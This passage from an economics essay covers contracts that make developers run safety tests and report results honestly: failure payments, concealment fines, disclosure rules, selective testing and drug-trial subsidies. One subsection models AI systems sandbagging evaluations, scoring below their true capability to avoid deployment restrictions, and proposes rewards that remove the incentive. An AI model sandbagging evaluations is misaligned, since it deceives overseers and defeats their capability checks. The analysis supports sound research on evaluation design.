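The principal may also be able to choose which evidence to collect. Suppose one kind of follow-up flags 70% of dangerous products and 30% of safe ones, and another flags 50% and 20%. A flag from the second is slightly stronger evidence of danger, because it is 2.5 times as likely for a dangerous product as for a safe one, compared with 2.3 times for the first. But motivating the developer always costs less with the first. With two states and two kinds of evidence, the comparison depends on how far apart the likelihood ratios of the two results are, and the absence of a flag from the second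 follow-up is only weak evidence of safety.

With more than two states, the principal may be unable to buy some tests. Suppose a product may have no problem, a mild one or a lethal one, as in the last section, and the principal sees only whether a recall happens. For the developer to distinguish a mild alarm from a lethal one, the extra pay for saying "mild" must be highest when the problem is mild, lowest when it is lethal, and in between when there is no problem. But a recall is least likely when there is no problem, so any bonus based on recalls must be highest or lowest in that case. The principal would need another signal, such as the severity of injuries.

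All of this assumes that the developer can predict the later evidence only by learning about the product. If it can also find out how the accident figures will be compiled, it may do better by studying the method than by studying the product.

### When the report changes what happens

If a regulator blocks every product that the developer calls dangerous, nobody may ever find out whether they really were. The developer then can't collect its 3.91k for a correct alarm. To pay for alarms, the regulator would have to keep studying some of the blocked products, for example in a small trial.

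Häfner and Taylor (2018), in *Contracting for Research*, study a similar problem, in which a principal needs an agent both to do research diligently and to report the results honestly. The principal advances the cost of the research, and the agent can secretly keep some of the money and do no work. An agent that does the work learns whether the evidence for a project is positive or negative and how strong it is. The principal invests more after good news and later sees only whether the project succeeded.

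To get the research done, the principal has to reward the agent when the outcome supports the report, but this reward also tempts the agent to exaggerate. Suppose the agent has weak positive evidence. Reporting it as weak leads to a small launch with a 40% chance of success, while reporting it as strong leads to a large launch with a 70% chance. If the agent earns 1 when the launch succeeds, it gains 0.3 on average by exaggerating.

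The principal can remove this temptation by paying 0.3 for a weak report, whatever happens afterwards. In the best contract, this fixed payment shrinks as the reported strength rises and reaches zero for the strongest possible report. The agent then earns the same whatever strength it reports, so it has no reason to lie.

Häfner and Taylor find that the principal also does better by treating all very positive reports alike, and all very negative ones alike. It then invests a little less than it should after the most positive findings and a little more after the most negative ones. If it groups only the most extreme reports, the loss is small because its investments are still nearly right. The savings are larger, because limiting how strong a report can be gives every agent with weaker evidence less to gain by exaggerating, which lets the principal cut all the fixed payments.

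The agent's rent is highest when p, the prior chance that the project is good, is close to 0 or 1, because the agent can keep the research money and report what everyone already believes. The formula for the rent has p(1 − p) in the denominator. The denominator is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 5%, so the rent would be about five times as large at 5% if nothing else in the formula changed.

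Häfner and Taylor argue that journals could make spurious findings harder to produce by demanding stronger statistical significance, but that this would also give researchers more reason to inflate their results. They recommend rewarding convincing negative findings as well as positive ones, and paying scientists a basic amount when their findings are weak.

### Paying a share of the proceeds

The contracts so far require the principal to know what testing costs the developer. A principal that doesn't know could instead offer the developer a share of what the decision earns. *Contracts for acquiring information* (Clark and Reggiani, 2021) shows how to make such a contract cheaper without weakening it.

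In one example, a financial adviser helps an investor choose between a safe asset that always returns 5 and a risky one that returns 10 if prices rise and nothing if they fall. Prices rise one time in three. If the adviser gets 20% of the return, always recommending the safe asset earns the adviser 1 without any research.

The investor can save money by subtracting a fixed amount from the adviser's pay whenever prices rise. When they rise, the adviser would otherwise earn 2 for recommending the risky asset and 1 for recommending the safe one, so the investor can take 1 off both. The adviser doesn't control prices, so this doesn't change its reasons to do research. It now earns 1 if its recommendation was right and nothing if it was wrong, which is the same corner Whitmeyer and Zhang found. An adviser that does no research now earns 0.67 on average instead of 1.

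However, an adviser with a 20% share does only as much research as the investor would do if research cost five times as much. This is not a problem if the adviser can do only a limited amount of research and the share is large enough to make it do all of that. Otherwise the best contract may also need an adjustment, which under the entropy cost is a bonus or deduction attached to each recommendation. The adjustment lowers the pay for recommendations that are likely to leave the adviser at its liability floor, and raises it for those likely to leave the investor at its own limit.

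The case for a share is stronger when the principal doesn't know which tests the developer could run. Gabriel Carroll studied this problem in *Robust incentives for information acquisition* (2019), where the principal judges each contract by the worst that could happen under it. According to Clark and Reggiani's summary of his result, the best contract pays a share of output plus a transfer that depends on the state, and it may forbid some decisions.

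A share gives the principal some protection if the developer picks a test the principal doesn't know about. Suppose the principal knows of one test that costs the developer 1 and leads to decisions worth 10 on average, and it offers a 50% share. The developer can net 4 from that test, before any transfer. It will pick a different test only if that test also nets it at least 4, so the resulting decisions must be worth at least 8. A menu tuned to one particular test doesn't guarantee this, because the developer may know of another test that earns it more and helps the principal less. But 8 is only a lower limit, and a principal that knows the developer's costs well can usually get a better test for its money with a tuned menu.

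### Recognizing a menu that isn't working

A badly set menu affects the reports in ways the principal can see. The table shows what the principal would see over 200 products in the rare-danger example, of which 10 are dangerous on average. The contract pays 3.91k for a correct alarm, charges 0.68k for a false one and pays nothing for "safe". The figures come from the gap formulas.

| Situation | Alarms | Real dangers among them | Dangers missed |
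|---|---|---|---|
| Payments set correctly | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| False-alarm penalty half as large | 31 | 9 | 1 |
| No false-alarm penalty | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| Testing costs twice the estimate | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Testing costs over 2.15 times the estimate | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the principal drops the penalty for false alarms and still pays nothing for "safe", an alarm never pays the developer less than "safe" does. The developer therefore raises an alarm every time, without testing anything, and earns 0.20k on average. If the principal underestimates the cost of testing by enough, the developer says "safe" every time.

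If a developer always says "safe", the principal has to widen the gaps in both states. Suppose testing costs twice the estimate. If the principal doubles only the reward for a correct alarm, it gets plenty of alarms, but only 29% of them are right. For half of the alarms to be right, the principal also has to double the false-alarm penalty.

The principal can count the alarms right away, though it must wait to learn how many were right. But when danger is rare, it needs many reports before the count is informative. A developer that tests exactly as intended will still report "safe" for 20 products in a row 18% of the time, and for 50 in a row about 1% of the time.

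## Getting bad results reported

The menus in the last section pay the developer for an opinion, which it could make up. Test data are harder to make up because a real trial leaves patient records, dates and laboratory files that the principal can check. But the developer can still withhold the data. Suppose, then, that any result the developer reports is genuine, but that it may report nothing, in which case the principal can't tell whether the test failed or never took place.

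### Reporting a failure and running the test

Let the product be worth V0 to the developer without a reported test, VS after a reported success and VF after a reported failure. The principal pays f for a reported failure. A developer that hides a failure keeps V0, but the principal finds out with probability d and fines it K. (If being found out also costs the developer sales, K includes them.) The developer reports a failure if

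VF + f ≥ V0 − dK.

This reporting condition is no use if the developer never runs the test. With p as the chance of success and c as the cost, it runs the test if

pVS + (1 − p)R − c ≥ V0,

where R is what a failure leaves the developer with. R equals VF + f or V0 − dK, whichever is larger, since the developer will choose the better of reporting and hiding.

In this example, V0 = 10, VS = 14, VF = 2 and c = 1, in millions of dollars, and p = 0.7. If the developer can hide failures freely, it still has 10 after a failure, so testing is worth 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 11.8. That is more than the 10 it has without testing, so it tests and hides any failure. Out of 100 developers, the principal sees successes from 70 and hears nothing from the other 30.

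Now suppose the law forces every developer to disclose its test results, and nobody can evade it. A failure leaves the developer with 2, so testing is worth 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 9.4. The developer does better by not testing, so there is no result to disclose.

A failure payment of 2 raises the value of a reported failure to 4 and the value of testing to exactly 10, so a payment slightly above 2 makes the developer prefer to test. The developer will also report failures if hiding them is worth no more than 4, which requires dK to be at least 6, such as a 50% chance of losing 12.

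The table gives the outcome for other combinations.

| Payment for a reported failure (f) | Expected penalty for hiding (dK) | Value of testing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.8 | tests and hides failures |
| 0 | 5 | 10.3 | tests and hides failures |
| 0 | 7 | 9.7 | doesn't test |
| 0 | 10 | 9.4 | doesn't test |
| −2 | 5 | 10.3 | tests and hides failures |
| −2 | 12 | 8.8 | doesn't test |
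| 2.5 | 7 | 10.15 | tests and reports failures |
| 8.5 | 0 | 11.95 | tests and reports failures |

When developers are fined for reporting failures (the rows with f = −2), they hide failures if hiding is easy and don't test if it is hard. A fine on concealment gets failures reported, but only by developers that have already tested, and it can deter them from testing in the first place. With no failure payment, the developer here stops testing once dK passes 6 but would start reporting failures only at 8, so no fine on concealment gets it to both test and report.

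The smallest failure payment that works is the larger of 2 and 8 − dK. Without enforcement it is 8, which costs the principal 2.4 on average because three tests in ten fail. Each extra unit of expected penalty saves the principal 0.3, until dK reaches 6 and the average cost falls to 0.6. Further enforcement doesn't reduce the average cost, but it gives the principal more choice about how to pay. Once dK is at least 8, the developer reports without being paid to, and the principal can pay the remaining 0.6 as a flat fee for any reported test, a success bonus of 0.86 or a failure payment of 2.

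Dahm, González and Porteiro study a regulator that spends resources on detecting firms that withheld information and fines those it catches. They find the same trade-off, in which stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information.

If the developer can't pay a fine, the principal can withhold its pay. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, analyse an agent that can skip a costly safety step and loses its pay if an inspection catches it or if visible harm follows. Suppose the contract pays 10, the step costs 1, and skipping it causes harm 2% of the time. Without inspections, an agent that skips the step saves 1 and loses 0.2 in expected pay, so it skips. Inspecting 8.2% of the time is enough to prevent this, or 3.1% if the contract pays 20. The same arithmetic applies to a developer that forfeits its pay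 when the principal finds a hidden failure. Fallah and Jordan also warn that a principal with few inspectors may send them only to the agents that are cheapest to inspect, which gives every agent a reason to make itself more expensive to inspect.

### Charging less for a confession

Regulators sometimes reduce the fine for a firm that reports its own violation. Kaplow and Shavell gave the standard argument for this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a regulator finds 25% of violations and imposes a fine of 8 for each, so a violator expects to pay 2. If the regulator charges 2, or slightly less, to anyone who confesses, violators have a reason to confess. The deterrent is about as strong as before, and the regulator no longer has to look for those who confess.

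This is the reporting condition with a negative f. It works because reporting costs the firm nothing except the fine, so V0 and VF are equal. A developer that loses 8 in product value by reporting a failure won't report it in exchange for a smaller fine. If dK is 2, the principal would have to waive the whole fine and also pay the developer 6.

The argument also assumes that the violator knows what it did. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) considers firms that must audit themselves to learn whether they comply with environmental rules, and that may fear the findings will count against them. Suppose a firm has a 30% chance of an unnoticed violation and an audit costs 0.3. If the firm doesn't audit, it expects to pay 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in fines. If it audits and pays 2 to confess any violation it finds, it expects to pay the same 0.6 plus 0.3 for the audit. A discount large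 enough to make firms report violations they know about is therefore too small to make them look for others.

The regulator could cut the fine for a confessed violation to 1, which makes the audit just worthwhile. But this also halves what a firm pays if it violates deliberately and then confesses. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the fine for confessed violations at 2 and raise the fine to 12 for violations it finds at firms that never audited. Not auditing then costs a firm an average of 0.3 × 0.25 × 12 = 0.9, the same as auditing and confessing. This requires the regulator to know whether a firm ran an audit, which is often easier than finding out what the audit found.

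### The argument over compulsory disclosure

The example so far has kept V0 at 10, as if buyers inferred nothing when a developer reports no result. If buyers know that every developer has a result, they should infer that an unreported one is bad. Economists call this argument unravelling, and the usual reference is Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Buyers value a product with no reported result at the average of all such products. The best of these is better than that average, so its seller reports. The average then falls, the next seller reports, and so on until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by reporting.

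In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) used similar reasoning to conclude that, paradoxically, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. In the example, suppose all developers can test at a cost of 1, and buyers know it. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers treat silence as a hidden failure, so a product with no reported result is worth 2 instead of 10. Testing is still worth 9.4, so the developer tests. If disclosure is mandatory and everyone obeys, buyers can infer from silence that the developer has no result to hide. The product is then worth 10 again without a test, so the developer leaves it untested.

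The discussion so far assumes that more testing is good. Shavell (1994) disputes this in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finding that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information. In the example with V0 fixed at 10, a developer that can hide failures gains 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from the test before paying for it. But the test raises the average value of the product only from 10 to 10.4. The other 2.4 comes from buyers, who overpay by 8 for a failed product in three cases out of ten. If these values capture everything that matters, the test costs 0.6 more than it adds, and it is better that a compulsory disclosure rule stops it. Shavell therefore favours compulsory disclosure for sellers. Buyers may need the freedom to stay silent, since a buyer that had to reveal why a piece of land is valuable would have little reason to survey it.

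Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reopened the question by looking at firms that sell to many consumers and can't capture everything the product is worth to those consumers. If the demand curve is a straight line, a firm under compulsory disclosure gains half of what society gains from information about risk. The 0.4 in the example would then correspond to a social gain of 0.8. A test that costs 1 would still be a waste, but one that costs 0.6 would be worth running, and a compulsory rule would stop it too.

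In this model, developers face different testing costs, so some never test, and buyers can't assume that a silent developer is hiding a failure. Suppose half the developers in the example find testing too expensive. Of every 100, 50 are then silent because they have no result and 15 because they failed. If buyers value a silent product at the weighted average of 10 for untested products and 2 for failed ones, it is worth about 8.2. The developers that failed benefit from being indistinguishable from those that never tested, which lose 1.8 each through no fault of their own. The gain from testing rises from 2.8 to 4.1 because staying untested has become less attractive.

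Voluntary disclosure thus produces more tests and more published successes. But consumers also buy some products they would otherwise have avoided and pass up some untested products they should have bought. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better, but say they found no simple condition for telling which.

They say compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could control how much firms test, since it would no longer discourage testing. In practice, regulators know too little to order the right tests. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test the brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for 30 minutes of exposure to a flame but not for toxic smoke. Paying for reported tests can partly replace such orders. In the example, getting the test run under compulsory disclosure costs the principal 0.6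 on average, which is justified if the result is worth at least that much to people other than the developer and its customers, such as bystanders or makers of similar products.

### Making the seller pay for the harm

Under strict liability, a firm compensates everyone its product harms, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that the choice between the two disclosure rules then doesn't matter. Buyers who expect full compensation don't care how risky the product is, so a developer that reports a failure sells as much as one that hides it. The developer still has a reason to test, because it needs to know how much compensation it will owe when it sets the price. Consumers then buy less of a dangerous product because its price is higher. The firm even gains by disclosing the danger if consumers can reduce it themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals, and lose their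 right to compensation when they don't.

Negligence rules, under which a firm pays only if it was careless, don't have this effect. In the model, firms take the required care and pay nothing, so their incentive to hide a bad result is as strong as before.

So strict liability could replace both the fine and the failure payment if the developer can afford the damages and the victims can trace the harm to the product. Neither condition is likely to hold for a start-up, or for a disaster on the scale of the refinery explosion mentioned earlier.

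### Sellers who already suspect something

*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) studies sellers who know more than buyers even before they investigate, such as a homeowner who suspects that underground water threatens the foundations. With such sellers, compulsory disclosure no longer gives the right incentives, because some investigate only to prove that their house isn't one of the worst, while others stay ignorant to pass for the average.

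In Bar-Gill and Porat's analysis, disclosure depends mostly on whether good or bad news is useful. Sellers will volunteer useful good news, for example that a site's foundations are solid enough to support an office building. But if bad news is useful, because someone could repair the damage, sellers who are free to stay silent will withhold it and the survey is wasted. In most safety tests, bad news is the useful kind, which counts against voluntary disclosure. Bar-Gill and Porat find exceptions, though. For instance, buyers may make repairs as a precaution when a seller says nothing, and a seller that investigates may make the repairs before the sale.

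They also propose a compromise in which the seller must disclose what it knows, but only after the buyer has signed. The seller then has less to fear from a bad result than under ordinary compulsory disclosure, so it investigates more often. The buyer still finds out in time to fix the problem.

A right to stay silent is also hard to grant, because a buyer could ask the seller, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the law requires a truthful answer, disclosure is no longer voluntary. Bar-Gill and Porat conclude that a voluntary disclosure rule works only if the seller may lie in reply.

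### What buyers make of silence

In theory, unravelling leads every seller except the worst to disclose, but this often doesn't happen. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, gives the same reason as Polinsky and Shavell, that some silent sellers have nothing to report.

Strong sellers may be silent too. *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites Luca and Smith's finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Bederson and colleagues similarly found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them. A top school presumably expects applicants to know its standing already. An applicant who took silence as a sign of a poor ranking would have avoided the best schools.

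This matters for setting f and K because V0 partly reflects what buyers pay when a seller stays silent, and the penalties can change that price. Dye finds that sellers may disclose less often when the damages for withholding or the chance of being caught rises. This is probably because the damages go to the buyers. A buyer who may collect compensation later will pay more for a silent seller's asset today, so V0 rises with dK, and can rise by more than dK does. A fine paid to the regulator wouldn't compensate buyers, so it shouldn't raise V0 in this way.

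In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) find that the risk of a lawsuit for hiding bad news also has the side effect of making firms disclose less good news, presumably because investors then take silence as a good sign. Marinovic and Varas still think stricter law can be an efficient way to get information to investors. But a principal that introduces a fine for concealment should expect V0 to change, and should then recalculate the failure payment.

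### Testing until something passes

A developer that can test cheaply and in private can keep testing after a bad result and show only the successes. It can also choose easy tests from the start. *Test Design* concludes that when sellers choose the information they provide, simple pass-or-fail certificates will probably dominate the market, and that a social planner would set a higher standard for passing.

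Fu (2017), in *Optimal Contract to Reward Private Experimentation*, works out how to reward someone who reports selectively. In the opening example, a professor has to write a fair reference for a student who may have taken many exams and internships but mentions only some. The student is good or bad and doesn't know which. A good student passes every test and a bad one passes some by luck, so a single failure proves the student is bad. The professor wants the reward to match the student's true worth as closely as possible, while the student wants the largest reward possible.

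In Fu's example, 40% of students are good and worth 3, and the rest are worth nothing. A bad student passes 40% of tests, and each test costs the student 1. A student who passes two tests has an 81% chance of being good, and so is worth 2.42 on average. The best contract pays 2.86 for two passes and 0.44 for a report that includes a failure. The student expects to spend 1.64 on tests but is worth only 1.2 on average, and won't begin unless the professor covers the 0.44 difference.

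A student who fails the second test could hide the failure and try again. Getting another pass would take 2.5 attempts on average and cost 2.5, but the second pass would add only 2.42 to the reward, so the student stops and reports the failure. If the second pass added more than 2.5, the student would hide the failure and keep trying.

That is what goes wrong if the professor asks for three passes. Three passes make the student worth 2.74 on average, and a single jump of that size would tempt a student who failed the last test to keep going. The reward therefore has to climb in steps:

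| Report | Two passes required | Three passes required |
|---|---|---|
| A failure and fewer than two passes | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| A failure and two passes | – | 1.15 |
| Two passes and no failure | 2.86 | 0 |
| Three passes and no failure | 2.86 | 3.65 |

The last step is exactly 2.5. A student who reports two passes and no failure under the three-pass contract gets nothing, because the student has either stopped early or hidden something. With these steps, the professor overpays students who have shown they are bad, and in this example does better by asking for only two passes.

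A developer with many cheap tests is in the student's position. The principal can stop it from testing past a failure by ensuring that each extra success adds no more to the reward than a developer with a flawed product would have to spend, on average, to get one by luck. Making tests harder to pass by luck helps because it raises that cost. Making tests cheaper lowers it, so the reward for each extra success has to be smaller.

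### Failures that never happened

Paying 0.44 for a failure only works if students can prove they took the test. Otherwise, every student can collect 0.44 by claiming to have failed. Fu shows that the professor then can't pay more for a report with a failure than for one with the same passes and no failure. By Fu's formulas, the two-pass contract then pays nothing for no passes, 0.69 for one and 3.11 for two. The average payment is still 1.64, but the money that compensated students who failed with no passes now goes to those with at least one pass.

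For a product developer, a made-up failure has a price, because the market then treats the product as a failed one. Otherwise it is like careless work that always fails, so the earlier effort condition applies, with VS and VF + f in place of the two payments:

VF + f ≤ VS − c/p,

which in the example means that f can be at most 10.57. With the lower limit from before, the failure payment has to lie between 2 and 10.57 if dK is at least 6, and between 8 and 10.57 if there is no enforcement at all.

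That range is comfortable for a product with a 70% chance of success. But a reported failure doesn't harm a product the developer has already decided to drop, so any payment for failure gives the developer a reason to invent one. The principal should therefore pay for failures only when there is evidence that the test took place, such as enrolment records or a registration filed before the start. Even then, a failure payment above the cost of the test makes it profitable to run genuine tests on hopeless products, and this problem gets worse when developers know their products' chances of success.

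### Holding back during the test

A party can hide or invent results after a test, but it can also deliberately underperform during the test to avoid a result whose consequences it dislikes. The record would then be complete and genuine, so requiring full disclosure would not expose the underperformance.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, applies this to the evaluation of AI systems, where researchers call it sandbagging. In the model, a high score reveals a capability that leads the designer to restrict the system's later deployment, so a high score is the bad result. The system can score anything up to its true capability. Scoring lower costs it half the square of the shortfall. The designer uses the score with probability ω, each point of a score it uses cuts the chance of deployment by ν, deployment is worth B to the system, and δ discounts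 the future. The system holds back

δBων,

or scores zero if its capability is smaller than that.

Suppose the capability is 1, B is 2, δ is 0.9 and ν is 0.5. The system scores 1 if the designer never uses the score, 0.55 if the designer uses it half the time, and 0.1 if the designer always uses it. The test measures performance perfectly in all three cases, but the more often the designer uses the score, the further it falls below the system's capability.

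All systems with a capability above 0.9 hold back the same amount when the designer always uses the score, so a designer that knew B could add the shortfall back. But the designer usually won't know B, and it can't tell apart systems with a capability below 0.9, because they all score zero. The exact amounts depend on how much a system is assumed to lose by underperforming. A system loses almost nothing from a small shortfall here, so even a weak link between scores and restrictions lowers the score a little. The model also assumes that the system values deployment and foresees how the designer will use the score. The results follow from these assumptions and are not evidence that any particular system behaves this way.

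Rewarding the system for the bad result helps here too. If the designer adds a reward worth 0.9 to the system for each point of any score the designer uses, the reward cancels the loss from restricted deployment, and the system scores 1 however often the designer relies on the test. Setting the reward too high doesn't distort the measurement, because in this model a system can't score above its true capability.

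## Setting terms when the developer knows the odds

A firm that has run a drug's early trials usually knows the drug's chances better than the charity it asks for money. If the principal doesn't know p, the chance of success, it has to make the same offer to developers of strong and weak products, and the payments determine which developers come forward.

### One offer gives one cut-off

Suppose careful testing costs c and a developer that refuses the contract gets nothing. By accepting, it gains

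f + p(s − f) − c.

The developer's expected profit is a straight line in p, so it crosses zero at most once. If s is larger than f, developers accept when p is at least (c − f)/(s − f). If f is larger than s, they accept when p is at most that ratio. If the two payments are equal, either everyone accepts or nobody does. With c = 2, for example, paying 10 only for success attracts every developer with p of at least 0.2. Paying 10 only for failure attracts every developer with p of at most 0.8, if we ignore for now that they might fail on purpose.

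A single cut-off is often not what the principal needs. Suppose a perfect test passes exactly the sound products, so that p is also the chance that the product is sound. Releasing a sound product brings a gain of G, and releasing a flawed one does harm of H. If the principal would otherwise withhold the product, the test lets it release the sound ones, which is worth pG on average. If it would otherwise release the product, the test lets it stop the flawed ones, which is worth (1 − p)H. The test is worth the smaller of the two:

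min(pG, (1 − p)H).

With G = H = 10, the test is worth 5 when p is 0.5 but only 1 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, because in those cases the principal already has a good idea of what to do. If the test costs 2, only developers with p between 0.2 and 0.8 should run it.

The prize of 10 excludes weak products but not very strong ones. A developer with p = 0.95 receives 9.5 on average for a test worth 0.5.

### Why a menu doesn't help

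Offering several contracts does not let the principal exclude developers at both ends and keep those in the middle. Each developer picks the contract that is best for it, so its payoff is the highest of several straight lines. As with the menus of reports, this gives a convex curve, which can be below zero only on a single interval. The developers in that interval refuse, and the ones who accept are on either side of it.

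This is the opposite of what the principal wants. Suppose the principal offers a choice between a prize of 2.5 and a failure payment of 2.5. Developers with p of at least 0.8 take the prize, those with p of at most 0.2 take the failure payment, and everyone in between refuses, so the principal gets tests only from the developers who shouldn't run them.

A longer menu can't solve the problem. If developers with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 both refuse, every contract on the menu has an expected payoff below zero at both values. Each contract's expected payoff is a straight line in p, so it is also below zero everywhere between them, and a developer with p = 0.5 refuses too.

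The argument assumes that refusing is worth the same to the developer at every p. The principal can change this by making the developer responsible for untested products as well. Suppose the developer can release its product without a test, and it receives 10 for every sound product it releases and pays 10 for every flawed one:

| Chance of success | Best payoff without a test | Payoff with a test | Choice |
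|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −1 | withholds without testing |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | tests |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7 | releases without testing |

Now only developers whose odds are between 0.2 and 0.8 run the test. However, they must be able to pay 10 if the product is flawed. A low enough liability floor allows this penalty, but many start-ups can't afford it. Contracts can also depend on how a product performs after launch. Liu and colleagues find conditions under which a launch bonus combined with a share of the product's later value meets two efficient cut-offs.

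The upper cut-off disappears when the law keeps untested products off the market, as it does for new medicines. A test is then worth pG however high p is, so the principal only has to exclude the weakest products. A single offer can do that, but the principal still has to choose its terms.

### Grant, prize or failure payment

Suppose a trial costs 40 and a successful product earns the firm 120 on the market. Firms whose chance of success, p, is at least one-third will run the trial without help. The principal also wants firms with p as low as 0.3 to run it. A firm with p = 0.3 expects to earn 36, which is 4 less than the trial costs. A grant of 4, a prize of 4/0.3 = 13.3 or a failure payment of 4/0.7 = 5.7 would each make up the difference.

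All three attract the same firms, but they pay the stronger firms different amounts on average:

| Firm's chance of success | Grant of 4 | Prize of 13.3 | Failure payment of 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 8.7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 12 | 0.6 |

Only the firm in the first row needs help to run the trial. The firm with p = 0.4 would have run it anyway, so any payment it receives is a windfall. The failure payment gives the smallest windfall because stronger firms fail less often, and the prize gives the largest.

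Payments to firms that would have tested anyway can far exceed payments to firms that test only because of the offer. Suppose 100 firms have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Without an offer, 67 of them test, and any of the three offers raises this to 70. The principal pays a total of 280 in grants, 607 in prizes or 140 in failure payments, which is 84, 182 or 42 per extra trial, although a trial costs only 40. The extra firms succeed about 32% of the time, so a success must be worth at least 265 to the principal to justify the grants, 575 to justify the prizes and 133 to justify the failure payments.

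Prizes, usually justified as a reward for careful work, also reward firms for having had good prospects from the start. Rietzke and Chen (2016), in *Push or Pull?*, find that performance pay may not be the best choice when the agent knows more than the principal about a project's prospects, even if output is the only informative signal of an essential input.

### The limit on paying for failure

Ridley and colleagues account for both these windfalls and the risk of careless work. In their model, a charity funds a late-stage drug trial, and the firm knows the trial's chance of success from earlier trials. The charity can pay a grant m at the start, a prize s after a success and a payment f after a failure, but it can't charge the firm anything. The firm values a dollar paid after the trial at only δ dollars today, while the charity doesn't discount later payments.

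As before, a careless trial costs αc and always fails. A firm that signs the contract and then neglects the trial therefore gains m + δf − αc. If this is positive, it is profitable for every firm with a hopeless drug to sign. The grant and the failure payment must therefore satisfy

m + δf ≤ αc.

If a trial costs $400 million and α = 0.7, the charity can pay a grant of at most $280 million. If δ = 0.55, it could instead pay up to $509 million after a failure. This limit doesn't apply to the prize, because a careless firm never wins it.

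Because of this limit, the charity sometimes uses a prize despite the large windfalls. If the drug would earn little on the market, a weak but worthwhile candidate may need more than αc in support, so the charity pays the largest grant it safely can and adds a prize. If the drug would earn more, the grant is enough by itself. At still higher profits, the charity can replace some or all of the grant with a failure payment, and eventually profits are high enough that the firm needs no help.

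The charity should not combine a prize with a failure payment, because the amount it would pay regardless of the result is just a grant that arrives late.

Delay also determines whether a failure payment is cheaper than a grant. Suppose again that firms' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and let t be the chance of success of the weakest firm the charity wants to attract. To help that firm as much as a grant of 1 would, the failure payment must be 1/(δ(1 − t)). The firms that accept fail (1 − t)/2 of the time on average, so the charity pays an average of 1/(2δ), which is less than the grant only if δ is above one half. Ridley and colleagues likewise find that the best contract includes no failure payment when δ is below one half.

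A loan that the firm repays only if the trial succeeds could avoid the delay. Like a failure payment, it costs the charity money only when the trial fails, but the firm gets the money at the start. If the chances of success are spread evenly, the loan costs the charity at most half as much as an equally effective grant, however impatient the firm is. A careless firm would keep the whole loan, so the loan can't exceed αc. The charity that Ridley and colleagues describe can't collect repayments, but they cite other work in which successful firms do repay.

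In theory, the charity could offer a different contract for each chance of success. Ridley and colleagues find that a single take-it-or-leave-it offer is best when the chances are spread evenly. For the other distributions they tried, it achieves at least 99% of the best possible value. Leaving out failure payments can reduce the charity's value by 20%.

### What this means for particular diseases

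Ridley and colleagues apply the model to 29 infectious diseases. They measure each disease's burden in years of healthy life lost and assume that a successful drug would reduce it by 10%. The charity values each year of healthy life saved at $2,000 in poorer countries and $12,000 in rich ones. The firm earns $24,000 for each year saved in rich countries and nothing elsewhere. Its sales start after six years and last for ten, and it discounts future money at 10.5% a year.

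The table shows the best contract for some of these diseases, in millions of dollars.

| Disease | Trial costs 400 | Trial costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leprosy | nothing | nothing |
| Trypanosomiasis | nothing | grant of 70, prize of 59 |
| Dengue | grant of 280, prize of 516 | grant of 70, prize of 158 |
| Malaria | grant of 280, prize of 2,083 | grant of 70, prize of 809 |
| Cysticercosis | grant of 280 | failure payment of 105 |
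| Acute hepatitis A | grant of 214, failure payment of 120 | failure payment of 47 |
| Tuberculosis | failure payment of 243 | nothing |
| HIV/AIDS | nothing | nothing |

Leprosy gets no support because a new drug would help too few people to justify the trial. HIV/AIDS gets none either, since a new drug would earn enough that firms need no help unless the trial costs more than $3.3 billion.

Malaria and tuberculosis do similar amounts of harm in poorer countries, but in rich countries tuberculosis causes the loss of about 240 times as many years of healthy life as malaria does. A firm therefore already has a strong reason to succeed with a good tuberculosis drug but almost none with a good malaria drug, which is why the malaria contract has such a large prize.

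The recommendation of a grant plus a prize for malaria holds under a range of assumptions. When Ridley and colleagues tried five other distributions of firms' chances of success, the grant stayed at $280 million, while the prize ranged from $820 million to $2.9 billion. A prize remains part of the best contract for trials costing from $1 million to $5 billion. Funders currently rely almost entirely on grants, so adding a prize would be a major change.

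### Why the tuberculosis result is fragile

The failure payment for tuberculosis is much less certain. Under the same five distributions, the best contract for a $400 million trial includes a failure payment in only one case. In three cases the firm gets nothing, and in the fifth it gets a grant of $124 million.

In the model, a firm without help would run the trial if its drug had at least a 6.4% chance of success. The failure payment lowers this cut-off to 4.3%. If drugs' chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, firms would test 94 drugs in 100 without the payment and 96 with it. Each extra trial would cost the charity about $5.5 billion, which is worthwhile only because a successful drug is worth $128 billion in the model. In practice, few firms are likely to have a drug with a 5% chance of success ready for a large trial. If such drugs were rarer than in an even spread, the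 charity would be paying almost entirely for trials that would have happened anyway.

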